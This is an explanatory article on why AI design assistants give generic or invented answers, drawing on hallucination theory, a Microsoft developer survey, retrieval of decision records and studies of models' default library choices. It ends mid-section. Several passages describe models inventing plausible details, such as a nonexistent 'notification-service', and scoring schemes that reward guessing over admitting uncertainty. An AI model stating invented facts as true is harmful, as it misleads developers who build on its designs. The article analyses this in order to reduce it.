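# Generic and invented answers from AI system design assistants: their effect on trust, and how project-specific context reduces them

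## Design assistants, local context and the two ways they fail

System design is the part of software engineering that determines a system's structure. Designers divide the system into components, define the interfaces the components use to exchange data, choose technologies such as databases and message queues, and set quality requirements for response time, traffic capacity and data access. These decisions are hard to undo because a team may have written a year of code that depends on a bad one before discovering the problem.

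Since at least 2023, developers have used large language models for part of this work. These programs produce text by continuing patterns learned from very large collections of writing and code. A design assistant is such a model, alone or as an agent with tools, used to propose or review the structure of a software system. Its training covers software in general but cannot cover local context, which is the facts true of one project or organisation, such as past decisions, existing services, rules and team size. When those facts are missing, a design assistant tends to fail in one of two ways. It may return generic output, an answer that would suit many projects but ignores what is particular to this one, or it may hallucinate, stating an unsupported detail as fact.

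### What goes in and what comes out

In *Using LLMs in Software Design*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 291 design conversations with ChatGPT that developers had shared on GitHub between May 2023 and January 2025, and found 376 design tasks in them. Interfaces and protocols were the most common subject, with 73 tasks. Another 52 tasks concerned overall architecture, 43 concerned data models and 39 concerned restructuring existing code. The rest concerned dependencies between components, performance, security, design patterns and user interfaces. A typical conversation had about five rounds.

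Developers' requests often contain little detail. One developer brought a rough idea for a "Smart Pantry" app, and ChatGPT proposed a REST interface, the usual way for a phone app to communicate with its server. Another asked for an architecture for an agricultural sensor platform and received a design with MQTT (a light messaging protocol for devices), Kafka (a platform for moving large streams of events), stream processing, a time-series database and live dashboards. Both answers are sensible but would also suit many other pantry apps and sensor platforms, and the study was not designed to assess whether either fitted the developer who asked. Wang and colleagues surveyed 65 practitioners, who reported six limitations, including dependence on project context.

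Newer tools can read and change a code base as well as give advice. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a 90-minute discussion in July 2026 among 22 practitioners and academics, many of whom use such tools. One participant said that Claude agreed a component should become a separate service and, after a short exchange, carried out the split. Another starts with a detailed plan because a one-line prompt leads the tool to make assumptions that differ from what the developer had in mind. The group also observed that AI lacks information about a team's skills, its strategic goals and its company's constraints. These are the unmeasured impressions of one conference audience, but they show why a missing fact does more harm now than when the output was only text, because an agent can build on a wrong assumption before anyone has read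 it.

Research in this area is young. Wang and colleagues cite a count of studies on language models in software engineering from 2017 to the start of 2024, in which 0.92% were about software design. In *Generative AI for Software Architecture*, Esposito, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed the academic and trade literature on architecture. They found that hallucination was among the challenges named most often, and that most of the studies did not rigorously test the models' output.

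### Two documents that hold local context

In this made-up example, a two-person team inside a larger company runs a web shop. It stores its data in PostgreSQL, a relational database, and uses RabbitMQ, a message broker, to queue messages from one service and deliver them to another. The team now wants to send customers a confirmation of each order. Two short documents are relevant to how it should do this.

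The first is an architecture decision record, or ADR:

```
ADR 7: RabbitMQ for all messaging

Status: Accepted

Context: Two developers run the shop. RabbitMQ already carries
stock updates. Every further broker would need its own monitoring,
upgrades and expertise.

Decision: We will send all messages between services through
RabbitMQ. We will not introduce new message brokers.

Consequences: We operate one broker. We cannot easily replay
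old events.
```

The entry *Architecture Decision Record* on Martin Fowler's website credits Michael Nygard with the term, but not with the idea of keeping a log of decisions, which is older. Nygard's article, Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), introduced the format, which has five parts. The title is a short noun phrase. The context describes the technical, political and social forces at work in neutral language. The decision states the response to those forces in full sentences beginning "We will". The status marks the record as proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded. The consequences describe the results of the decision, including unwelcome ones. A record runs to one or two pages and is kept in the project's repository with the code. Teams record only decisions that affect the system's structure, non-functional characteristics, dependencies, interfaces or construction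 techniques. If a team later reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

Nygard proposed the format because a newcomer who meets a puzzling decision without its rationale can only accept or change it blindly. A design assistant without access to the records is in much the same position, but it also has no indication that a decision was made.

The second document is an entry in the company's infrastructure catalogue, a maintained list of its services, interfaces and resources with their owners and dependencies. This one follows Backstage's *Descriptor Format of Catalog Entities*, the documentation of an open-source platform for such catalogues:

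```
apiVersion: backstage.io/v1alpha1
kind: Component
metadata:
  name: mail-gateway
  description: Sends e-mail for requests it reads from RabbitMQ
spec:
  type: service
  lifecycle: production
  owner: platform-team
  dependsOn:
    - resource:default/rabbitmq
  providesApis:
    - mail-api
```

For a software component, the format requires a type, a lifecycle stage and an owner. Listing dependencies and interfaces is optional, so a valid entry can lack the facts a designer most needs. The catalogue lists what exists, while the ADR gives the team's reasons for allowing some things and ruling out others.

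### Three answers to one request

Suppose the team types, "Design a way to send order confirmations to our customers." If the assistant has neither document, one likely answer is to publish an event to Kafka whenever a customer places an order and have a separate consumer read the events and send the messages. Everything in this answer may be true, since Kafka can do this and many companies use it this way. But the answer is generic. It would give two people a second broker to run and go against a decision they have already made.

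Another possible answer is to call the company's existing "notification-service" and pass it the order number. The name is plausible, and reusing an existing service is good advice, but this service is a hallucination, a detail the assistant invented.

A grounded answer, one tied to the project's own artifacts, would propose publishing a message to RabbitMQ for mail-gateway to pick up, and would cite ADR 7 and the catalogue entry as its reasons. It would leave the queue name and message format open, because neither document gives them. An assistant that filled them in unasked would be inventing again, even if the rest of the design was well grounded.

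The two failures call for different checks. A program can flag "notification-service" by comparing every service name in an answer with the catalogue. The Kafka proposal would pass such a check because Kafka is real and the answer describes it accurately. Only someone who knows about the decision would see the problem. But the difference between the failures can depend on a single phrase. If the assistant had written "since you do not yet have a message broker", the generic proposal would have rested on a false statement. Developers who use these tools also group the two failures together. One requirement that *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) drew from a survey at Microsoft is that a design tool "must not silently invent requirements, assumptions, or generic patterns".

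Generic output is a failure when local facts would have changed the answer, but it is not always a fault. The familiar pattern may be the best choice for a new project with few constraints, and some developers want an overview of the usual options.

### Why a model fills the gap

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that this step produces errors even if the text contains none. They compare generation with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can serve as such a judge, since one can count everything above a certain probability as valid. The rate at which the model generates errors then obeys

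err ≥ 2 · err_valid − |V|/|E| − δ

where err_valid is the rate at which it misjudges validity, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and of wrong statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the true frequencies. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. So where a model cannot tell right from wrong statements, and wrong ones greatly outnumber right ones, it will produce wrong ones. Birthdays are the standard case: each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones, and no pattern connects the name to the date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, the authors expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

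The theorem concerns facts in general and the paper does not test it on software design, but it is easy to see how it applies. The name of a company's mail service is arbitrary, like a birthday. "Mail-gateway", "notification-service" and "mailer" are equally plausible, and the correct name probably appears in no public text. Kafka's role in event-driven systems, by contrast, is a regularity that recurs in many articles and repositories, which also makes Kafka a natural default when a request leaves the choice open. The same training therefore produces accurate general patterns and fluent guesses about private details, in the same tone.

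Developers of models then train them further, partly so that they admit what they do not know. Here the scoring of tests gets in the way. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that has probability p of being right can expect p − c(1 − p) points from answering. That is more than 0, and guessing pays, when

p > c/(1 + c).

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and to 90% with a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which does not agree with its formula.) With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Most tests are scored this way. Of ten influential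 benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing real software problems from GitHub and gives an admission of uncertainty the same score as a broken patch.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the work, shows how much this can distort a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if a point is subtracted for each error, it scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8.

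The same paper reports a February 2026 test of a simple remedy on four larger models, in which each model generated two answers and abstained if they disagreed. For GPT-5, the share of correct answers fell from 49% to 42%, while the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. Most people designing a system would accept that trade, but it would lower the model's score on a leaderboard based on accuracy. All of these figures come from general-knowledge questions, so they show the incentive to guess but don't measure how often it leads to invented services in a design.

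Human raters may add to the pressure from test scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters, whose preferences shape a model's later training, often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Researchers also disagree about how far hallucination can be reduced. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, which would mean that hallucination can only be managed. Kalai and colleagues argue, however, that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed list of answers, did sums and otherwise said "I don't know". The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because the proof concerns a model that has to be right on every input, while Kalai and colleagues describe one that may decline to answer. A design assistant can also decline to answer, or ask the user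 a question.

This theory explains invented details better than generic answers. Kalai and colleagues set aside what they call latent context, where an error can't be detected from the question and answer alone. For example, a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and the model answers about mobile phones. The Kafka proposal is one such case. The scoring argument still applies indirectly, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" usually gives none for a clarifying question such as "Which broker do you already run?"

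### How retrieval supplies the missing facts

The obvious remedy is to give the model the documents. If there are only two, the team can paste both into the request. A company with hundreds of records and services needs retrieval, also known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches the stored documents and adds the best matches to the model's input before the model answers.

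Gupta, Feitosa and Dhar (2026) describe a simple version for decision records in *Context Matters*. A small language model converts the query and each past record into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The program ranks the records by the cosine similarity between the query's vector q and each record's vector d, (q · d)/(|q||d|), which is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. It then copies the top K records into the prompt, where K is a small number fixed in advance. The main model writes its answer from this prompt.

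The number of records to copy is a matter of judgement. Gupta and colleagues note that too little context leads to generic decisions, while too much may exceed the model's input limit or distract it with irrelevant history. Similarity also measures topic rather than authority. A superseded record about message brokers resembles its replacement, so a search that ignores the status line may return the wrong one. Wording also affects the ranking. The team's request uses the terms "order confirmations" and "customers", but ADR 7 contains neither, so whether it ranks near the top depends on how well the vectors capture the connection between confirming an order and sending a message.

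Retrieval also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a test without penalties for wrong answers rewards guessing whenever the search doesn't find a confident answer. If the search finds ADR 7 but misses the entry for mail-gateway, the assistant will choose the right broker but will have to guess which service sends the mail.

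## A survey of 860 Microsoft developers

In July 2025, researchers from Oregon State University and Microsoft asked Microsoft developers where they wanted help from AI and where they did not. Some developers complained that AI repeated familiar patterns and invented details in design work. *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) uses the survey to examine which tasks developers want help with and why. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird, Badea and Sarma, April 2026) draws on the written answers to describe 22 systems that developers want, five of them for design and planning. The evidence on design work is limited to developers' opinions, since the researchers did not build any of the systems or examine any designs.

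### How the researchers collected and sorted the answers

The researchers emailed 8,000 developers, chosen at random across product groups, roles and regions, and offered a raffle of ten $50 gift cards. They received 1,193 responses (14.9%). They removed 152 incomplete responses, 59 with mechanical patterns such as the same rating throughout, 98 that failed an attention check and 24 from people with no experience of AI tools. That left 860 developers, of whom 57.4% were in North America and 73.8% identified as men. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. All the respondents work for one very large company with a pro-AI culture, and a small firm with no catalogue and few written decisions might want different tools.

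Each developer answered questions about up to three kinds of work. For each kind, the researchers asked where AI should play the biggest role, and what the developer did not want it to handle and why. 548 developers received the design and planning questions, but only 223 of them wrote substantive answers.

Three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, independently read the answers and proposed themes. GPT-5.2 then merged the proposals into one list. Two researchers compared every theme with the answers cited in support of it, and split, merged, added or removed themes until they agreed. All three models then applied the approved themes to every answer, and a theme counted if at least two models assigned it.

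The models agreed closely, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.81 and 0.97 across themes, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This shows that the models applied the themes consistently. It is weaker evidence that they interpreted the developers correctly, because all three could make the same mistake and the researchers only spot-checked the final assignments.

### The architecture studio

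The researchers developed answers from 62 of the 223 developers (27.8%) into an "architecture studio", an interactive tool for getting from requirements to a design. The earlier web shop example shows how it would work.

The studio would begin with a design state, a record of the goals, constraints, open questions and options explored so far. It would fill in what it could by retrieving ADRs and entries from interface and infrastructure catalogues. For the shop, the design state would record that every order must be confirmed, that ADR 7 bans new message brokers and that mail-gateway exists.

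Next, the studio would generate several substantially different architectures and compare their trade-offs. Designs that differed only in the name of the queue would not count as separate candidates. One candidate might publish a message to RabbitMQ as soon as a customer places an order. Another might run a job every ten minutes that finds unconfirmed orders in PostgreSQL and publishes a batch of messages. The batch job would be slower, but it could try again later if RabbitMQ were down.

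The studio would prompt the team for any missing fact that affected the design. Here it should ask how soon a confirmation has to arrive, because the answer could rule out the batch job. It would also record why each option came up and why the team dropped it. If someone suggested Kafka, the record would list ADR 7 as the reason for rejecting it, so the team wouldn't have to repeat the discussion a month later.

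Parts of this idea already existed when the researchers ran the survey. *System-driven Cloud Architecture Design Support with Structured State Management* (2025) presents CloudArchitectBuddy, an application that keeps a structured state and guides the user through cloud architecture decisions.

### Tools for reviewing designs and tracing decisions

The design analyzer, based on 46 answers (20.6%), would review a developer's existing design. It would work out the components, data flows and trust boundaries from documents and diagrams, then mark any requirements that the design does not cover. It would find hidden dependencies by comparing the design with the infrastructure catalogue. It would also run what-if scenarios, set out the trade-offs in a table, and point to the evidence for each criticism. Without that evidence, developers could waste as much time on a dependency invented by the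 analyzer as on a service invented by a design assistant.

Another 44 answers (19.7%) led to a "decision context and provenance graph", which would recover the reasons for past decisions. It would collect code history, documents, tickets, notes and conversations that people had agreed to share, and store the findings as dated facts and decisions linked to the originals. It would also connect each decision to the later ones that depend on it. One developer gave the example of a one-minute recovery point objective, which means that a failure may lose at most one minute of data. This target affects how often the system copies its data, and therefore its complexity and cost. If the target later changed, the graph could list the components to reconsider. Because it would track dates and warn about stale sources, it should also be less likely than plain similarity search to return a superseded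 ADR.

Developers wanted tools to use local context in other work too. In the part of the survey about writing code, 65 of 353 developers (18.4%) wanted help that *To Copilot and Beyond* turned into a proposal for a persistent map of a code base, with its conventions and the reasons behind them. For infrastructure, 34 of 101 (33.7%) wanted help with deployment pipelines and infrastructure definitions. The paper describes this work as so specific to an organisation that public examples often teach the wrong patterns. One developer hoped someone would train an AI on an internal pipeline system because the system's documentation was notoriously poor. Retrieval would help little there, because there would be little good documentation to retrieve.

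### How strong the demand is

The researchers' online supplement, *Research Opportunities Summary* (2026), lists the themes behind the five design systems. They are much broader than the systems:

| System | Theme assigned to the answers | Answers (of 223) |
|---|---|---|
| Design-to-sprint workbench | Project planning, task breakdown and status updates | 68 (30.5%) |
| Architecture studio | Architecture ideas and design copilot | 62 (27.8%) |
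| Design analyzer | Design review, risk and trade-offs | 46 (20.6%) |
| Decision context and provenance graph | Context retrieval and knowledge synthesis | 44 (19.7%) |
| Design document and diagram workspace | Documentation, specifications and diagrams | 34 (15.2%) |

The full text of one answer counted towards the architecture studio is "System Architecture & Design". Another, counted towards the provenance graph, is a request for help understanding an unfamiliar code base. So 27.8% is the share of developers who wanted help with architecture and design ideas. The researchers combined many partial requests to describe a tool that reads ADRs, asks questions and records rejected options, so the figure doesn't measure how many developers asked for that whole tool. The percentages overlap because one answer could include several themes.

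The 62 developers make up 7% of the 860 respondents. The actual demand is probably higher, because most respondents left no usable answer about design, and a person who mentions one wish may have others. Developers also rated their wish for AI support in design and planning at 3.94 out of 5 and their current use at 2.57.

Yet *AI Where It Matters* places system design among the tasks to "de-prioritize". The two results are compatible because the paper ranks tasks against one another. Average ratings for coding, quality work and infrastructure were higher, between 4.11 and 4.32, so a task can rank below average and still attract considerable interest. Developers also had reasons to hold back from using AI for system design, since more of them called it demanding than any other task (90.7%), and 91.3% identified with it. The paper attributes the task's low rank to gaps in AI's abilities and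 a poor fit with the context of the work, which a tool with better access to local context might partly overcome.

### Complaints about familiar patterns and invented details

*To Copilot and Beyond* identifies participants by number. P359 expected AI to use "the same known pattern regardless of the design particularities". P195 complained that its designs "bias toward old known solutions rather than a modern solution". (*AI Where It Matters* prints the same complaint under the number P188, so the two papers contain one such complaint, not two.)

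Both developers dislike familiar designs, but P359 wants a design that fits the project, while P195 wants more modern solutions. Decision records could help with the first but hinder the second, since ADR 7 would keep an assistant on RabbitMQ even if a newer broker suited the shop better. P359 wrote that AI "would probably" behave like this, so the remark is a prediction and may not describe anything that happened.

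P456 wrote, "I don't trust the AI to design anything; it hallucinates". P483 wanted a reason for each suggestion, because without one "I also can't tell if it's hallucinating or not". By that argument, a missing source is a problem even when the answer is correct. If an assistant recommends mail-gateway without citing the catalogue, a developer who does not know the service has to check it as carefully as they would the invented notification-service.

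The paper illustrates each of these complaints with a single quotation and does not count how many developers made them. The supplement reports that 13 of the 223 developers (5.8%) asked for more accurate output or for citations they could check. One of them called hallucination "my only complaint with AI today". Concern about accuracy is probably more common than this count suggests, because the developers were asked where AI should play the biggest role, not what was wrong with it. None of the supplement's seven design themes covers familiar patterns, so the survey does not measure how common that complaint is.

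Some developers will accept errors in exchange for ideas. In another part of the survey, they chose the five most important of eight qualities for an AI tool. Choudhuri and colleagues found that the odds of choosing reliability and safety were 18.15 for coding and 0.49 times as high, or 8.9, for design and planning. These odds correspond to probabilities of 95% and 90%, so almost everyone still wanted reliability in design work. The odds of choosing "goal maintenance", meaning that a tool keeps up with the user's changing goals, were 1.45 times as high for design as for coding. An invented option may do little harm in an early brainstorm, where a developer expects to discard most of the ideas, but it does more harm once someone starts to build on it.

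### The limits developers set

The researchers used the answers to set three limits on the architecture studio. It must not make the final decision, which P774 wanted to keep because it is "the part that people should be accountable for". It must not silently add requirements, assumptions or generic patterns. It also must not produce a complete design in one step, without first gathering context and letting the developer steer. The design analyzer would have to show its reasoning and sources for every criticism. The provenance graph would have to separate evidence from guesses and respect restrictions on sensitive data.

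The paper groups the conditions that recur across the 22 systems under four headings: a declared limit on what the tool may do, provenance, a signal when evidence is missing or confidence is low, and access to only the data and systems the task needs. Provenance and signals of uncertainty directly address invented details. They do less about generic output, because a proposal to use Kafka can cite accurate public documentation and express justified confidence that Kafka would work. To expose generic output, a tool would also have to show which facts about the project it had considered.

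Developers want AI to take over the assembly work around their craft but not the craft itself, a pattern the researchers call "bounded delegation." In design, that would mean letting a tool gather records, draft alternatives and find gaps while a person chooses. *To Copilot and Beyond* gives two reasons for this boundary. The first is that current tools are unreliable, which may matter less as models improve. The second is that developers want to own their decisions and answer for them. The researchers expect this second reason to last because some developers didn't want to hand over even tasks they thought AI could handle.

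The survey cannot show whether the boundary will last, because the researchers asked only once. The wording of the question may also have made the boundary look firmer than it is, since asking what AI should not handle encourages everyone to name a limit, including people who had not thought of one before.

A later analysis offers a partial check. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, report the same numbers of invitations, responses and exclusions, so they almost certainly used the same survey. They took the 448 developers with substantive written answers and placed 1,535 responses about particular tasks on a five-level scale:

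1. AI has no role.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer decides and does the work.
3. AI does the work, but nothing takes effect until the developer approves it.
4. AI decides and acts unless the developer stops it.
5. AI decides and acts alone.

Developers accepted a median autonomy level of 3 across all tasks, but 2 for design and planning. Their odds of accepting more than any given level were 58% lower for design and planning than for coding. They also accepted less autonomy in tasks they identified with, as bounded delegation would predict.

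But the boundary varied from developer to developer. Developers with one standard deviation more AI experience had about 30% higher odds of accepting more autonomy, and those with one standard deviation more risk tolerance had about 39% higher odds. Experience may make people more willing to delegate, or people who are already willing may use AI more. The measured task types, attitudes and experience explained only 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy, but adding stable differences between individual developers raised the figure to 49%. A design tool with one fixed level of autonomy would therefore suit some members of a team much better than others.

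*You Shall Not Pass!* also expresses less confidence than *To Copilot and Beyond* that the line will stay where it is, although all four researchers behind the earlier paper also worked on the later one. It concludes that "the next model release may move it again", but that the need for meaningful work will probably last. The participant in the July 2026 architecture discussion who let Claude split off a service was already closer to level 3 than to level 2, though one person's account cannot show that the median has moved.

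## What models choose when a request leaves the choice open

Researchers can test predictions like that of the Microsoft developer who expected AI to reuse one familiar pattern everywhere. They give a model the same open coding request many times and count its answers. The option it picks most often is its default choice. Most of these counts cover programming languages and libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. Choosing either is a design decision, but a smaller one than dividing a system into services. Direct evidence on architecture choices is much scarcer.

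### Libraries and programming languages

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models requests that left the choice of technology open. The final version, published in July 2026, has the same main figures. The models, which include GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out between November 2022 and November 2024, and all are well behind current ones. Each request went to a fresh session with no system prompt or project files, so the models had no local context.

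To test library choice, the researchers gave eight models 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with reference solutions. They told each model to use at least one external library, collected three answers per task and recorded what the code imported. All eight models imported the same three libraries most often: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. No model used more than 39 different libraries across all the tasks. In 35% to 45% of the cases where a model imported NumPy, depending on the model, the reference solution didn't use it.

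NumPy was not necessarily the wrong choice in those cases, since a reference solution is only one way to do a job. The instruction to use an external library might also have pushed the models towards a familiar one. The researchers tested this on two models by softening or dropping the instruction, and the same few libraries still dominated. Only an explicit request to stay within Python's standard library clearly reduced their use.

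The researchers also asked each model 100 times for the initial code of several new projects. They then compared the most common libraries with alternatives that were gaining stars on GitHub (a way for users to bookmark a project) more quickly:

| Kind of request | Common choice | Faster-growing alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Computation tasks | pandas, 58% of tasks | Polars, never |
| Visualisation tasks | Matplotlib, 57% of tasks | Plotly, one task |
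| New web server | Flask, 88% of answers | FastAPI, 9% of answers |
| New distributed computing project | Dask, 52% of answers | Ray, 16% of answers |

The table shows that the models favoured older libraries, but it doesn't show that they chose badly, because stars measure popularity rather than suitability. The defaults also differed somewhat between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, used FastAPI more often than Flask.

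The results for languages are stronger evidence of bad choices, because the requests contained a reason to avoid the default. Twist and colleagues wrote five project descriptions with requirements that Python meets poorly, such as high performance or direct control of the machine. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), with eight models tested on each project. No answer used Rust, which is designed for speed and memory safety.

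One of the projects was a low-latency trading platform, where small delays can cost money. Seven of the eight models most often wrote it in Python, but when the researchers asked the models to rank the best languages for the same job, seven put C++ first and the other put Rust first. The request didn't ask for a quick first version, which could have justified Python. Across the 40 combinations, a model's top recommendation differed from the language it used most in 33 (83%).

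Much of the contradiction disappeared when the researchers told GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder to list the best languages first and then use the list to choose. The top-ranked language became the most used in eight of ten combinations, compared with three of ten under the plain request. For the trading platform, GPT-4o-mini went from using Python in every answer to using C++ in every answer. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, had much less effect, and Qwen-2.5-Coder wrote the platform in Python at every temperature tested.

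So the models could state the relevant facts about C++, but they did not apply them to the choice when asked only for code. Local context is a harder problem, because asking for a list of the best message brokers would never reveal the web shop's ADR 7.

### Agents working in existing projects

An agent working in a repository has more context to draw on. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) written by five coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. The pull requests came from 1,832 GitHub repositories, each with more than 100 stars.

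The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, and their choices followed the norms of each language. In TypeScript, which is common in web interfaces, they often used React. In Go, they relied mainly on the standard library, as Go programmers tend to. NumPy appeared in 125 of the 7,190 Python pull requests, or under 2%.

The two samples differ in more than the presence of a project, so the project may not explain all of the sharp contrast with the earlier study. A larger sample will contain more libraries, and TypeScript, which the earlier library test did not cover, accounts for 2,495 of the 3,988. Many BigCodeBench tasks also involve calculation and charts, for which NumPy is an obvious choice.

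The agents also seldom faced an open choice. About 22% of the pull requests imported an external library, but only 1.3% added a new dependency to the project, so most of the imports probably reused something the team had already chosen, such as React in a React project. Twist and Zhang suggest that project context encourages broader library use. That would fit the idea that existing code overrides a model's defaults, but they had no comparison group of agents without that context.

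The new dependencies suggest that context may not be the whole explanation. The agents made 2,128 additions, involving 1,119 different libraries. Much of that variety came from a few pull requests that created entire projects, where there was presumably little existing code to follow.

### Why the same options recur

These preferences probably come partly from how often each option appears in the training data. A library that appears in most public examples of web servers is likely to appear in most of the web servers a model writes. Twist and colleagues doubt that frequency alone explains the preference for Python, which became the language with the most contributors on GitHub only in 2024. An even sample of GitHub should have produced a more balanced mix of languages. They suspect that model developers add extra Python to the training data or encourage its use in later training.

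Later training usually includes preference tuning, which adjusts the model towards answers that human raters prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Verbalized Sampling* that these raters systematically favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They argue that this bias is a central cause of mode collapse, in which a model's answers narrow to a few typical ones.

A simplified calculation shows how the bias can compound. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y before tuning. A common method of tuning maximises the reward from raters minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. The best solution makes the probability of each answer proportional to p(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is its reward. Suppose three libraries are equally good, but raters give a bonus for familiarity equal to α · log p(y). The tuned probabilities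 are then proportional to

p(y)^(1 + α/β).

When α equals β, the exponent is 2, and starting shares of 60%, 30% and 10% for the libraries become about 78%, 20% and 2%. With an exponent of 3, they become about 89%, 11% and 0.4%. The most common library's share grows even though it is no better than the other two.

Some evidence also suggests that variety disappears during preference tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work by Liu in which variety survived supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, but fell during preference tuning. Afterwards, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, each received answers that all meant the same thing. Some of that agreement is desirable, since a factual question should have one answer. Applying the result to a model's choice of library is an inference.

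Researchers can also change a model's default by altering its internal activity. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between one language or library and another, then added that difference while the model generated code. This made the target language or library much more common in the output of three open-weight models. It often influenced the output even when the prompt requested the opposite, which shows that a strong enough internal preference can work against a written instruction.

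These defaults can change between versions of a tool. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) describes a study in which Ong and Vikati gave 2,430 open-ended prompts to three versions of Claude Code. The recommendation changed completely from Prisma to Drizzle, a rival database library, between two of the versions. A team that accepts the default may therefore get different advice after an update, even if its project hasn't changed.

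### Whether a second model helps

A developer who asks a second model may get some of the same defaults. Twist and colleagues ranked libraries by how often each of the eight models used them on the benchmark tasks. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The models agreed less consistently on new projects, so a second model may be more useful there.

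Work on creative writing suggests stronger agreement, although researchers dispute how much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed just two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers, but there was no second cluster of similar size, only many rarer comparisons such as pickpockets, glaciers and candles.

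They also questioned how the original work measured similarity. It counted two answers as convergent if their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8, but 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8 because they answered the same prompt. Some excess similarity remained after correcting for this. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, much as asking for a list first changed the choice of language.

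*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. Getting a second opinion from a different model therefore adds more variety than asking the same one again, but answers from most pairs of models were still more alike than answers from pairs of people.

### A fault or a reasonable guess

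There is a good case for familiar choices. Twist and colleagues note that well-established libraries often lead to more reliable code, and that Python is easy to read. A popular tool is also easier to hire for and has more answered questions online. The researchers worry that people without the expertise to judge will accept an outdated or unsuitable option. The resulting code could then enter future training data and further strengthen the default.

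A small calculation helps to separate the two views. Suppose a default suits 70% of projects, and one assistant proposes it every time. Another assistant is right 70% of the time on every project, with errors that vary independently from one request to the next. Each team asks its assistant three times:

| | Always proposes the default | Makes varied errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of right answers | 70% | 70% |
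| Chance of three wrong answers for a project the default does not suit | 100% | 2.7% |
| Chance that the three answers include both right and wrong ones | 0% | 63% |

The two assistants have the same average, but the first fails the same 30 of every 100 projects each time their developers ask. If the default is Kafka, the web shop is one of those 30. Its developers would get the same proposal three times and could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation. The second assistant's answers would probably differ, which would give the developers a reason to look closer. Abstaining when two answers differ reduced GPT-5's errors on factual questions, but it wouldn't help with a constant default, because the answers would never differ.

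Varying the answer at random would not solve the problem. Suppose the default suits 70% of projects and a single alternative suits the rest. If an assistant knows nothing about the project and proposes the default 70% of the time and the alternative 30% of the time, it will be right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Always proposing the default would be right in 70%. Flask is therefore easy to defend for an unspecified web server. Python is harder to defend for a low-latency trading platform because the request's latency requirement is a reason to avoid it.

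### From libraries to architecture

Coding agents make the same kind of choice about the structure of whole systems. In *Architecture Without Architects*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) call the result "vibe architecting", meaning architecture shaped by the wording of prompts rather than by deliberate design. Someone who asks for "a todo app with auth" also receives a database, a login system and a way to deploy the app, with no record of why the agent chose them. Three popular app builders, Bolt.new, Lovable and v0, all default to React, TypeScript and the Tailwind styling toolkit.

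Konrad and colleagues surveyed six tools and identified five routes by which such decisions enter a system. The developer selects a model, and different models structure code differently. The agent divides the work into parts, and those divisions can become the boundaries between modules. Where the team has set no rules, the agent uses patterns from its training. Project templates come with a framework and database. The tool's own way of connecting to other services shapes how the new system connects to them. Few teams review these choices as architecture, because they arrive together in finished code within minutes.

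To illustrate the point, the researchers had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts:

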